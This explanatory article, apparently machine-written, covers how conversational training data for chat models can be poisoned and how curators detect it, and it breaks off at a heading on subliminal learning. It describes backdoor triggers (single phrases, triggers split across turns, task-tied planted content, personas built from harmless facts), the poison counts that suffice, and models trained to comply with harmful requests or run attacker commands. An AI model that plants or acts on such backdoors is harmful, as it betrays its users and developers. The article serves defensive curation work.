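# Data poisoning through planted patterns in conversational training data, and how curators detect it

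## How conversational training data is gathered and who could tamper with it

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to make the model behave as an adversary wishes. The adversary may crudely fill a dataset with nonsense, or more carefully insert a planted pattern, which is a regularity that the model will learn and later act on. A training example that contains all or part of a planted pattern is called a poisoned example. Chat models learn much of their behaviour from conversational data, which includes questions with answers, longer dialogues, and judgements about which of two answers is better. The companies that build these models gather this data from many sources. The curator, the person or team that decides which data a model learns from, rarely knows everyone who could have changed it.

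### From web text to a chat model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed the model a huge amount of text, most of it from the public web, and have it predict each token from the ones before. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more probable. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

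Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model to answer. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a response they want the model to give, and continue the same next-token training on these pairs, usually computing the loss only on the response tokens. These datasets are much smaller than the pretraining text and often contain thousands to millions of examples.

After that, developers train the model on evaluations of its answers. A person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. Some developers first train a separate "reward model" to predict these judgements, while others train on the pairs directly. When a program can check the answer, as with code that must pass tests, developers can skip the comparison and reward answers that pass. All training after pretraining is called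 post-training.

The records below are invented, but they have the usual shape.

| Kind of data | What one record holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | A stretch of running text | A paragraph from a gardening site on why tomatoes split after heavy rain |
| Fine-tuning pair | A prompt and a response | The prompt asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk; the response recommends about six minutes |
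| Multi-turn conversation | Several messages from a user and an assistant, in order | A user wants a packing list for Norway, the assistant asks which month, the user answers February, and the assistant returns a list that starts with thermal layers |
| Preference data | One prompt, two responses, a mark on the better one | The prompt asks for a summary of a lease; the mark goes to the summary that mentions the notice period |
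| Reward task | A task and a rule for scoring the attempt | The task is to write a function that sorts dates; the score is the share of tests it passes |

A model trained on a multi-turn conversation learns to produce each assistant message from everything that came before it. Text in the user's first message can therefore affect what the model learns to write several messages later, and a reviewer who reads only the last exchange will miss it.

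### What counts as data poisoning

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by what the adversary changes. In data poisoning, the adversary changes only the training data, and the victim then trains a model with their own procedure. In model poisoning, the adversary interferes with the training, for instance by changing the formula that scores the model's errors, and gives the victim the finished model. Only data poisoning leaves something in the dataset for a curator to find.

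An adversary can also plant a backdoor by editing a model's weights without any training, and screening the training data would not prevent this. A backdoor is a planted behaviour switched on by a trigger, which is an input feature such as a phrase. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers demonstrated a technique called Lazarus, which makes small changes to a model so that an agent (a model that takes actions, such as running commands) executes an attacker's command when a specific trigger appears (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons is enough, though frontier AI agents can identify the anomalous edits. Microsoft had not seen the technique in real use (Kobie, 2026, *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could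 create AI ‘sleeper agents’*).

Attacks on a model in use don't change its weights. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes data poisoning from "evasion attacks", which target a finished model while it is running. The terminology has since become less clear. Microsoft uses "AI memory poisoning" for attacks in which an outsider inserts instructions or false facts into an AI assistant's stored memory, and the assistant then treats them as the user's own preferences. The influence persists across conversations, as a planted pattern's would, but it comes from the stored memory and not from anything the model learned in training.

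### The usual threat model

A threat model is a defender's set of assumptions about what an adversary can do. Threat models for data poisoning usually assume that the adversary can add or edit some training examples but does not control the training code or the order of the data. The order matters because a model learns from examples in sequence, and later examples can partly overwrite the effect of earlier ones. An adversary who controlled the order could put the poisoned examples last. Under the usual assumption, the developer's shuffling scatters them among a much larger number of clean examples.

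Fendley and colleagues observe that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can therefore practise the attack beforehand. An outsider posting text on the web would have to guess which model will be trained on it and what other data that model will be trained on. Published success rates therefore tend to reflect what a well-informed attacker can achieve, such as an insider or someone targeting a popular open model with a standard training recipe.

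The assumption is also too narrow because an adversary who supplies data can omit some of it. Fendley and colleagues call poisoning by deletion an understudied area. It is difficult for curators to detect because removing whole examples changes what the model learns without leaving a poisoned example to find.

Attackers also differ in their goals. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) distinguishes targeted attacks, which make a model produce outputs the attacker has chosen, from nontargeted attacks, which degrade the model generally. A targeted attacker normally wants the model to perform as well as before on everything else, because a drop in quality would prompt an investigation. Ordinary benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence that the data is clean. The attacker may also write "clean-label" examples, whose labels a human judge would call correct.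 In a chat dataset, a clean-label example is a poisoned example whose response a careful reviewer would approve.

### Points of entry

Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get text into a pretraining corpus. Goldblum and colleagues use the term "passive manipulation" for cases where an adversary puts corrupted data online and waits for a harvesting bot to collect it. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, is an organised attempt to do this. It gives website owners links to a stream of corrupted data, which they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to find. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes the material as computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The project's stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore left open how many sites would adopt the method and whether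 AI companies could easily filter the material out.

Other tools and groups followed. TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026) covered a typeface that hides a site's real text from scrapers. A Reddit group created in January had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its best-known result came in June, when DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search answers falsely stated that President Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributed this partly to the activists' false posts and partly to the software's errors in combining sources. The posts reached the answer through live search, so the episode does not show that they had entered any model's training data.

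The attempts are real, but their effect on a trained model is unknown. They are also untargeted. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* gives the movement's goal as making future systems less useful, which is very different from making a model do one particular thing in response to a trigger.

The evidence that web text could carry a targeted attack comes from laboratory experiments. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on a corpus that was 0.1% poison, then turned each into a command-line agent with entirely clean post-training. When the trigger was present, the largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. On clean inputs, the agents behaved normally. Some effect remained even when only 0.0005% of the corpus was poison. Clean conversations in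 the later stages of training did not remove the backdoor. The attack worked better on larger models, but all three models are small by current standards, so it is unclear how far that trend continues. Anand notes that in another experiment, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor.

Public dataset repositories offer attackers a more direct route, because a developer may download a fine-tuning set and use it largely unchanged. Hugging Face, the largest such site, hosted over 100,000 datasets when Fendley and colleagues wrote. Two attacks reported in 2026 used the site to compromise computers rather than to poison training data. In July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems with the help of a malicious dataset. The dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads, and the intruder reached internal datasets and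 service credentials, according to Secure Blink's *Hugging Face confirms AI driven breach of cloud credentials*. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* describes a model repository, found by the security firm HiddenLayer in May, that reached number one on the site's trending list while distributing a program that stole data from anyone who ran it.

In both Hugging Face cases the payload was ordinary malicious code, not a planted pattern. In a February 2026 post, Microsoft distinguished malware in a model's files, which runs when somebody loads them and which scanners can look for, from a backdoor, which is a conditional behaviour the model has learned. The two cases still show that hostile uploads get onto a trusted site and that popularity is no sign of safety. Provenance, the record of where data came from and who could have changed it, helps with transparency, but *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points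 out that it cannot by itself establish that a model will behave safely.

Microsoft's *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 12 November 2026) discusses how poisoned post-training datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can hijack coding agents and trigger remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on someone else's machine. This matters to curators because a coding agent already has permission to run commands, so a planted pattern in its training data can do damage that a chatbot's bad answer could not. A poisoned checkpoint is harder for curators to deal with because it may arrive without its training data.

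*Malice in Agentland*, a paper on agents that learn from records of web browsing and tool use, tested three attacks. In the first, the adversary poisons the fine-tuning data directly. In the second, the developer starts from a base model that already contains a backdoor. In the third, the adversary poisons the environment in which an agent works while its developers collect training data. All three succeeded in the laboratory.

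Direct poisoning also represents what a dishonest annotator could do. Developers hire people, often through contractors, to write responses and to choose between them, and an annotator can add a poisoned example directly to the dataset without getting past a crawler or a filter. Goldblum and colleagues warned in 2020 that outsourcing data curation leaves organisations without trustworthy human supervision of it. Annotators are a concern because of their direct access to the dataset, although none of the 2026 incidents above came through them.

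When developers train on logged chats and user feedback, outsiders can contribute data without being hired. Goldblum and colleagues call this active manipulation, since the adversary sends corrupted samples directly to the system that collects them. Their two early examples are Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated in 2016, and commercial spam filters. In an attack on a filter called SpamBayes, the attacker sends junk mail padded with words from legitimate messages. The filter is trained on this mail as spam and starts to score real mail containing those words as spam too, without the attacker changing any labels. Similarly, a user whose chats go into a training set writes one side of the conversation and may rate the other. Research on recommendation systems, where fake users can promote a product with invented ratings, suggests what coordinated feedback might look like. Those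 results concern much simpler models than today's chatbots, and the Tay case is a decade old.

The last point of entry is text generated by another model. Developers often train one model, the student, on examples written by another, the teacher. An adversary who controls the teacher, or can influence what it reads while it writes, may shape thousands of examples without editing the dataset directly. The poisoned environments in *Malice in Agentland* work this way. Someone alters a page or tool that an agent encounters during data collection, and the recorded session becomes a poisoned example. The evidence for this route is also experimental.

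### Measuring an attack and a screen

Curators typically receive data in batches, which are sets of examples that they judge together. If a batch holds 10,000 conversations, 100 of them poisoned, a screen might flag 80 of the poisoned conversations and 198 of the 9,900 clean ones. Its true positive rate, the share of poisoned examples that it flags, would be 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of clean examples that it flags, would be 2%.

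Fewer than three in ten of the 278 flagged conversations are poisoned. If the batch contained only 10 poisoned conversations, the same two rates would give about 8 correct flags and 200 false alarms, and a reviewer would have to read about 26 flagged conversations to find each poisoned one. A curator cannot know beforehand which of these situations applies.

The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the trained model shows the planted behaviour. Suppose the curator removes all 278 flagged conversations, trains a model on the rest, and tests it on 200 prompts that contain the trigger. If the model shows the behaviour on 150 of them, the attack success rate is 75%. Some behaviours occasionally appear by chance, so the curator also tests a model trained on clean data. If that model shows the behaviour on 4 of the 200 prompts, or 2%, the remaining poison accounts for nearly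 all of the 75% rate. In this example, the screen caught four fifths of the poisoned conversations, but the 20 it missed were enough to plant the behaviour.

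## Patterns tied to a trigger, a task or a topic

The 20 poisoned conversations that got past the screen in the example above were 0.2% of the batch. Experiments with real models have planted behaviours with as little poison as that, and some with far less. Attackers can use so little because they usually teach the model a conditional rule, which it can learn from few examples, rather than try to change how it behaves in general. The rule is to respond in a certain way if a certain feature is present. That feature may be a phrase, a combination of phrases in different messages, a type of task or a subject. A developer who doesn't know the condition is unlikely to test for it.

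### How a model learns the condition

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to raise the score of each response token, and the adjustment grows with the gap between 1 and the probability that the model gave the token. A chat model may already give 0.95 to the next word of a routine answer, which leaves a gap of 0.05. For the first word of a response that the model would normally never give, the gap is close to 1, so the upward push on that word's score is about twenty times as strong. If the trigger is a rare string, clean examples almost never contain it, so training on them does little to undo what the poisoned examples taught.

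The poisoned examples alone don't determine which feature of the prompt the model will connect with the odd response. Suppose every poisoned prompt asks for a poem and contains a certain name. The model could learn to respond oddly to the name, to requests for poems, or to everything. Which of these it learns depends on the clean examples. If the data also includes requests for poems without the name, followed by normal poems, only the name predicts the odd response.

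Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, describe this with a small regression model. Each of p poisoned examples has two features, the task and the trigger, and shows the planted behaviour. Each of n clean examples has the task without the trigger and doesn't show the behaviour. The regression divides the credit for the behaviour between the two features, while a penalty keeps both coefficients small, much as fine-tuning tends to leave a model near its starting point. The penalty has the same effect as adding some examples without the behaviour: a of them with only the task, and c with only the trigger. Minimising the squared error gives the coefficient on the trigger:

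L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

L is the fraction of the planted behaviour that the model shows when the trigger appears in an ordinary chat. The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones apart from the trigger. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because a name is a small part of a prompt compared with the task.

With their illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data give an L of about 0.03, so nearly all the credit goes to the task. Adding 10,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to about 0.69, while unrelated clean examples, with a q of 0, leave it at 0.03. Clean data cannot make up for too little poison, though. With 100 poisoned examples, c/p is 15, and L never rises much above 0.06 however much clean data is added.

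The same effect appeared in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch in a corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. They trained the network on these and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. It then misread 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised the rate to 60.5%, and without the patch the network almost never made the mistake. Adding 9,000 more images of the other digits instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the rise came from the contrast between patched and clean images of 0 to 4, not from the extra data.

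A curator who pulls out a suspicious group of examples and trains a trial model on them alone may miss the poison, because it may only work when mixed with clean data. In another of Clarke and colleagues' tests, the poisoned examples were answers that game a grading rule, each under a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that instructs the model to game it. Developers use such prompts, a technique called inoculation prompting, to keep a model from cheating when nobody has asked it to. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on the poisoned examples alone. When they asked it unrelated questions under the same system prompt, a judging model scored 6.7% of its answers as misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When poisoned examples made up a fifth of the data and ordinary answers the rest, the rate was 15.7%.

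These models are small, and the regression is a simplification. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why a large enough number of poisoned examples can sometimes plant a behaviour with no clean data. But the basic tendency is common, even without an attacker. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, which covers seven experimental setups, reports that models often learn accidental patterns in their training data as conditions for a behaviour.

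### Why ordinary tests miss it

A test reveals a planted behaviour only if at least one test prompt meets the condition that triggers it. If the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one user prompt in a million, a test set of 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of containing it. Even then, reviewers would probably dismiss a single strange answer among 10,000 as a glitch.

Trying phrases that resemble the trigger doesn't help much either. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase followed them. One resulting model complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger. It refused 93% of those with a similar phrase instead, and all of those with neither phrase.

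Benchmark scores don't reveal the poisoning either. In another experiment by Souly and colleagues, a poisoned model with 6.9 billion parameters scored within one percentage point of the clean original on all eight standard tests.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The figure of about 250 poisoned documents mentioned earlier comes from the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, which tested whether a fixed number would be enough regardless of model size. Researchers had usually described poison as a share of the training data. On that view, larger models are safer because developers train them on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same share.

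The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest saw about 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and used three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

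Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and the rise in perplexity exceeded 200. With 100 documents, it failed. The researchers tested no numbers in between, so the threshold is known only to lie somewhere in that range. For the smallest model on its usual dataset, 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens. For the largest, they were 0.00016%, or fewer than two tokens in a million, and the attack worked about equally well. An outsider could easily produce 250 web pages, but getting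 them into a particular company's corpus would be harder.

To vary the conditions with less computation, the team then resumed training Pythia-6.9B from a saved halfway point. This time the planted behaviour was a switch from English to German. The share of poison ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and the amount of clean text in between had little effect. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made them less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates, as well as a certain number of examples, to learn the rule.

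Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to what a curator of conversational data deals with. For the Llama model described above, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public interface. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made it switch to German on more than 80% of prompts with the trigger, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is less than 0.1% of the largest dataset. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. The attack needed 20 poisoned examples to pass 80% at the highest rate tested and 90 at the lowest.

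In the experiments with harmful requests, the team always included as many refused requests without the trigger as poisoned requests with it. The training data therefore always contained the contrast that Clarke and colleagues found important. An attacker who cannot count on this contrast in the victim's data might need more examples, or would have to supply the contrasting examples too.

Further training on clean data weakened the planted behaviours, but at very different speeds. In the resumed pretraining runs, the German switch faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps. How fast it faded depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, and they could not explain why. When they put the poison at the start of fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero after about 100,000 subsequent clean examples. It is harder to predict whether a planted behaviour would survive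 a developer's full sequence of later training stages.

None of the behaviours in these experiments required a series of steps or a judgement about the situation. Gibberish is a nuisance, and switching to German is a harmless stand-in that researchers can measure easily. Complying with harmful requests is more serious, but the model could already write the answers and only had to stop refusing. Zhang's backdoored command-line agents did something more dangerous, but the models were even smaller. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours need more examples, and their largest model is small by current standards.

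The rule also applies only to conditional patterns like these. The strength of a diffuse signal, a pattern spread thinly over many examples, depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples.

### Triggers spread over a conversation

A curator has the best chance of finding a trigger when one unusual string always comes just before one unusual response. Two papers from 2024 showed how attackers can use a conversation to split the trigger up.

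Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, used subjects as triggers instead of fixed words, so there was no fixed string to search for. In one version, the conversation had to touch on an innocent trigger subject before the user asked a harmful question on a second trigger subject. A poisoned Vicuna-7B, an open chat model of the time, then answered the harmful question in 93% of tests, compared with 3% for a model trained only on clean data. When only one trigger subject was present, the poisoned model refused harmful questions 96% of the time.

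A few months later, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, put one trigger word in each of two user messages. They trained models to refuse a harmless request if both words had appeared and to answer normally if only one had. To teach this distinction, they added conversations with just one of the words and a normal answer. With 5% of the training data poisoned and rare words as triggers, Mistral-7B refused in 99% of tests with both words and in 3% or fewer with either word alone. Llama-3-8B was much less precise, refusing in 75% of tests with both words but also in about 38% with just one, which a developer would be more likely to notice. With first names as triggers, Mistral-7B refused just as reliably when the names came in reverse order.

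Splitting the trigger into parts gives a curator more possible triggers to search. With 10,000 candidate words, there are 10,000 possible single-word triggers, about 50 million pairs and more than 160 billion sets of three. The number is larger still if the trigger also depends on the order of the words or on which messages contain them. Testing 50 million pairs with a method that wrongly flags one in a thousand would produce 50,000 false alarms. If the trigger is a pair of subjects, the curator has no list of candidates to start from.

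An attacker can hide the two halves of a trigger only so well. Suppose a batch contains 100 conversations with both words and a strange response, 100 with only the first word and a normal response, and 100 with only the second word and a normal response. Half of the conversations containing the first word still have a strange response, which a simple word-by-word count would reveal. To bring that down to 5%, the attacker would need 1,900 conversations with only the first word and as many with only the second, which would make both words suspiciously common.

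Tong and colleagues also tried two existing word-by-word defences on prompts while the model was in use. The first removes words that are improbable in their context. On Mistral-7B, it stopped nearly all the attacks that used rare words, but about half of those that used first names still worked. The second looks for single words with a large effect on the model's internal activations. It barely reduced the attack, because neither half of the trigger has much effect by itself. The researchers did not use either method to clean the training data because they found that cleaning would take about six times as long as fine-tuning.

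More recent work has moved the trigger from the user's messages to the assistant's. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, chose an uncommon but ordinary word as the trigger. An innocent first question leads the model to use the word in its answer, and the model then complies with a harmful request in the next turn. Defences that check only users' messages miss the trigger. In tests on four open models with 5% poison, the attack success rate was between 84% and 100%.

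Those rates count only the conversations in which the model produced the word. At the same level of poison, it did so in 22% to 60% of attempts, so the attack as a whole succeeded less often than those rates. The word is also unusually common in the poisoned data. It appears in fewer than two in every thousand exchanges in three large chat datasets, but it was in at least one in twenty of the poisoned training conversations. A curator who counts the assistant's words as well as the user's could find it.

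The condition may be the turn number rather than a word. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to behave normally for eight turns and give a fixed response from the ninth turn on. The models gave that response on 98% of the target turns and almost never earlier. This isn't strictly data poisoning, because the researchers tampered with the training code and left the stored conversations unchanged, so a curator would have found nothing in the dataset. But the experiment shows that a model can learn to respond to its position in a conversation, and that testers who stop after a few turns can miss behavior that appears later.

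### A task as the condition

The attacks described so far depend on a condition that someone has to create, even if only by continuing to chat. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) studies poison that needs no special input because the condition is the task itself. For example, a user who asks for a poem gets one that mentions a particular country, while the model handles other tasks as usual. An attacker might use this for advertising or propaganda, and it would affect every user who asks for that task.

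Sun and colleagues built a training set from 50 examples of each of 20 ordinary tasks, 1,000 in all, plus 10 poisoned examples of a different task. Their main target task was writing a poem from a title. The planted content was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. Some versions always used the same item, such as a single country, and others used any member of a category, such as any country in Central America. Another model wrote the poisoned responses, and a third scored how naturally the planted content fitted in.

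They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on each of 16 variants of the poison. With the variant they were most vulnerable to, 11 of the 12 models showed the planted content in more than 70% of responses to the target task, and the highest rate was 91.5%. The planted content appeared in an average of 0.47% of responses to other tasks, and never in more than 6.6% in any single case. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by one percentage point on average.

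The 70% figure is the worst case for the developer. The attack success rate averaged 38.8% over all models and variants. The experiment also favoured the attacker because the clean data contained no examples of the target task, so the model learned how to write poems from poisoned examples alone. A real fine-tuning set with hundreds of clean poems might well weaken the effect. The models also went through the data six times, so 10 examples meant 60 exposures.

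Several choices made a large difference to the result. Some belong to the attacker and others to the developer.

| Choice | Options compared | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of one fixed item in each poisoned response | One; five | 26.0%; 57.7% |
| Length of the response | 100 words; 500; 1,000 | 33.7%; 26.0%; 11.4% |
| Target task | Poem from a title; story from a summary; story from given facts | 38.8%; 22.0%; 12.3% |
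| Tokens that count towards the loss (three models) | Response only; prompt and response | 38.6%; 17.7% |
| Weights that training changes (three models) | A small added set; all of them | 43.1%; 4.7% |

Model size had no significant effect. The target task mattered because some tasks leave more freedom in what to write: a three-word title allows a poem about almost anything, while a list of facts largely determines the story. Long responses were harder to poison because the planted content was a smaller part of what the model learned from each one.

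Whether the attacker did better with a fixed item or a category depended on the category. Using years as a category worked better than using a single year. The 10 poisoned examples contained only 7 different years, but the trained models produced 39 different years on average, so they had learned a rule about years in general. Using people's names as a category failed almost completely, and the models mostly repeated the two or three names they had seen.

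The choice of loss is the simplest of these factors for a developer to change. Usually only the response tokens count towards the loss, so the whole training signal comes from the responses, which carry the planted content in the poisoned examples. If the prompt tokens count too, much of the signal comes from predicting ordinary instructions, which dilutes the poison. The benefit varied too much between the three models that Sun and colleagues tested for a developer to rely on it. Including the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 37.1% to 4.4% for Qwen-2-7B, but only from 33.5% to 26.3% for Gemma-2-9B.

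Training all the weights appears to be an even better defence. The comparison is with LoRA, a popular and inexpensive method that trains a small added set of weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Sun and colleagues again attribute the difference to dilution. However, they used a learning rate ten times as high for LoRA, which may explain some of the gap, because Souly and colleagues found that a higher learning rate greatly reduces the number of poisoned examples an attack needs.

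### Poison made of harmless facts

A careful reader might notice that the 10 poisoned poems all mention a year. Some poisoned data doesn't contain the planted behaviour in any form, and the model learns it by generalising.

The best-known case of such generalisation was an accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to respond with insecure code. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. When asked whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no. A security reviewer could still have found fault with each training example, since the code was insecure.

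In separate work, Betley and other co-authors obtained a similar effect from individually harmless examples. As Clarke and colleagues describe it, the training data paired requests to name a bird with names from an 1838 book on American birds. All 208 names were real but had since gone out of use, and nothing in the data mentioned the 19th century. After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 responded in the manner of somebody from the 19th century on other topics.

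One possible explanation is that a model can make all these answers more probable either by learning 208 separate names or by shifting towards the kind of writer who would use all of them. It learned to imitate that kind of writer in pretraining, and the shift covers every example at once. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a related account in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, where they argue that a single mechanism, deducing implications by associating concepts, explains both why models generalise well from new facts and why they make false statements after learning them.

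Clarke and colleagues made the bird-name pattern depend on a trigger, a first name placed in front of each request that led to an archaic bird name. They put other first names in front of requests that led to bird names still in use. With 600 poisoned examples and no clean ones, at most 10% of the models' answers to general questions showed a 19th-century persona, even when the prompt contained the trigger name. With 20,000 clean examples added, the rate with the trigger name was 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model. The rate stayed low with other names. Another model judged the answers, and the researchers found it lenient, so the exact percentages are less certain than the difference between them.

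The number of poisoned examples mattered here too. When Clarke and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma with 100 poisoned examples, keeping the total the same, the rate was only 7.7%. The kind of clean data was just as important. Modern names for the same species produced the strongest effect, while general instruction data produced none. An attacker who controls only the poisoned examples therefore depends on what other data the developer includes.

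When the poison is strong enough to work alone, clean data can instead make the planted behaviour harder to notice. Clarke and colleagues describe another of Betley's experiments, in which 90 poisoned examples taught a model a persona. Trained on those examples alone, the model showed the persona with or without the trigger. When the data also included 3,000 ordinary answers that the model itself had written, the persona appeared only with the trigger.

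Curators would benefit from knowing in advance how far such a persona will spread. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from several families to adopt a persona in one subject area, then measured how often it appeared in that area and in others. They converted each rate to a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. On this scale, plotting the rates in the training area against those in other areas gave points close to a straight line. Models of different sizes and families, including Qwen and Llama, shared roughly the same line.

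Changing the learning rate or the length of training largely moved a model along the same line, so these settings reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model had learned. For unsafe behaviour, training only the later layers instead kept the persona strong in its own area while reducing it elsewhere. If the relationship holds for a curator's own model, the curator could measure a persona within one subject in a trial run and estimate how often it will appear in others, but would have to know which persona to look for.

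### What a curator can look for

A fixed trigger leaves a repeated string. In the pretraining experiment by Souly and colleagues, all 250 poisoned documents contained the same trigger, followed by text unrelated to what came before it. In a batch of 10,000 conversations, a curator can list every phrase that occurs in 50 or more of them and check whether the responses that follow are unusual. This is much harder in a corpus of 260 billion tokens, because company names, licence notices and website menus all recur far more than 250 times. A repeated string alone is weak evidence of poisoning there, so the curator has to look for the abrupt change in the text after it.

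When planted content is tied to a task, it creates an unusual link between the task and what the responses say. A single poem that mentions Honduras is not suspicious. But suppose that 1% of poems in a clean reference, a set of data trusted to be free of poison, mention a country in Central America. The chance that 10 independent poems all do so is one in 10²⁰. Even if the curator checked 10 million combinations of task and category, such a coincidence would be extremely unlikely. The curator can reveal the pattern by sorting the examples by task and counting Central American countries as a group. A search for repeated words could miss it, because the poems may name different countries.

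Patterns made of harmless facts give a curator the least to find. Each bird name is correct, so a curator who checked them one at a time against a reference book would pass them all. The names are suspicious only as a group, because they all come from one period, while ordinary answers to "name a bird" would include robins and sparrows. To notice this, the curator has to ask what a group of examples has in common and what sort of person would have given all of the answers. If the attacker has also tied the persona to a first name, that name is a repeated string, but first names are common in conversations, so it stands out only when the curator compares the answers that follow it with the answers that follow other names.

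## Signals spread thinly across a whole dataset

A curator who saw all the archaic bird names together could notice the pattern, but a diffuse signal may leave no visible pattern in the examples. Each example pushes the model very slightly towards a behaviour that has no visible connection with the example's subject, and only the combined effect is large enough to matter. The clearest demonstration uses lists of numbers.

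### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The experiment needs two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the procedure:

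1. The experimenters give the teacher a system prompt that describes a trait, such as an obsession with cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue thousands of short number sequences.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune the student on the remaining prompts and answers, without the system prompt.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in many different phrasings.

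The student's training answers contain only digits and separators, but they can still pass on a trait. Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits* reports that, in a test with OpenAI models, students trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured owls named owls more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before. Computer code and worked solutions to simple maths problems also carried the trait.

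Harmful traits can pass the same way. Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary of the study, reports that students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, point out that the effects are modest and that such students become somewhat worse in general without acquiring a specific harmful aim.

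Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal, and so does paraphrasing, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). The order of the numbers must therefore matter, so a curator who only counted how often each number occurs could miss the signal.

Most of this research uses simple preferences, but *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment in which the teacher had a backdoor. The teacher answered in French when a question contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number sequences acquired the same rule and almost never used French for questions with a man's name or no name. These students learned from the teacher's full probability distribution for each next token, which holds far more information than the text a curator would normally receive.

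### Why the student moves towards the teacher

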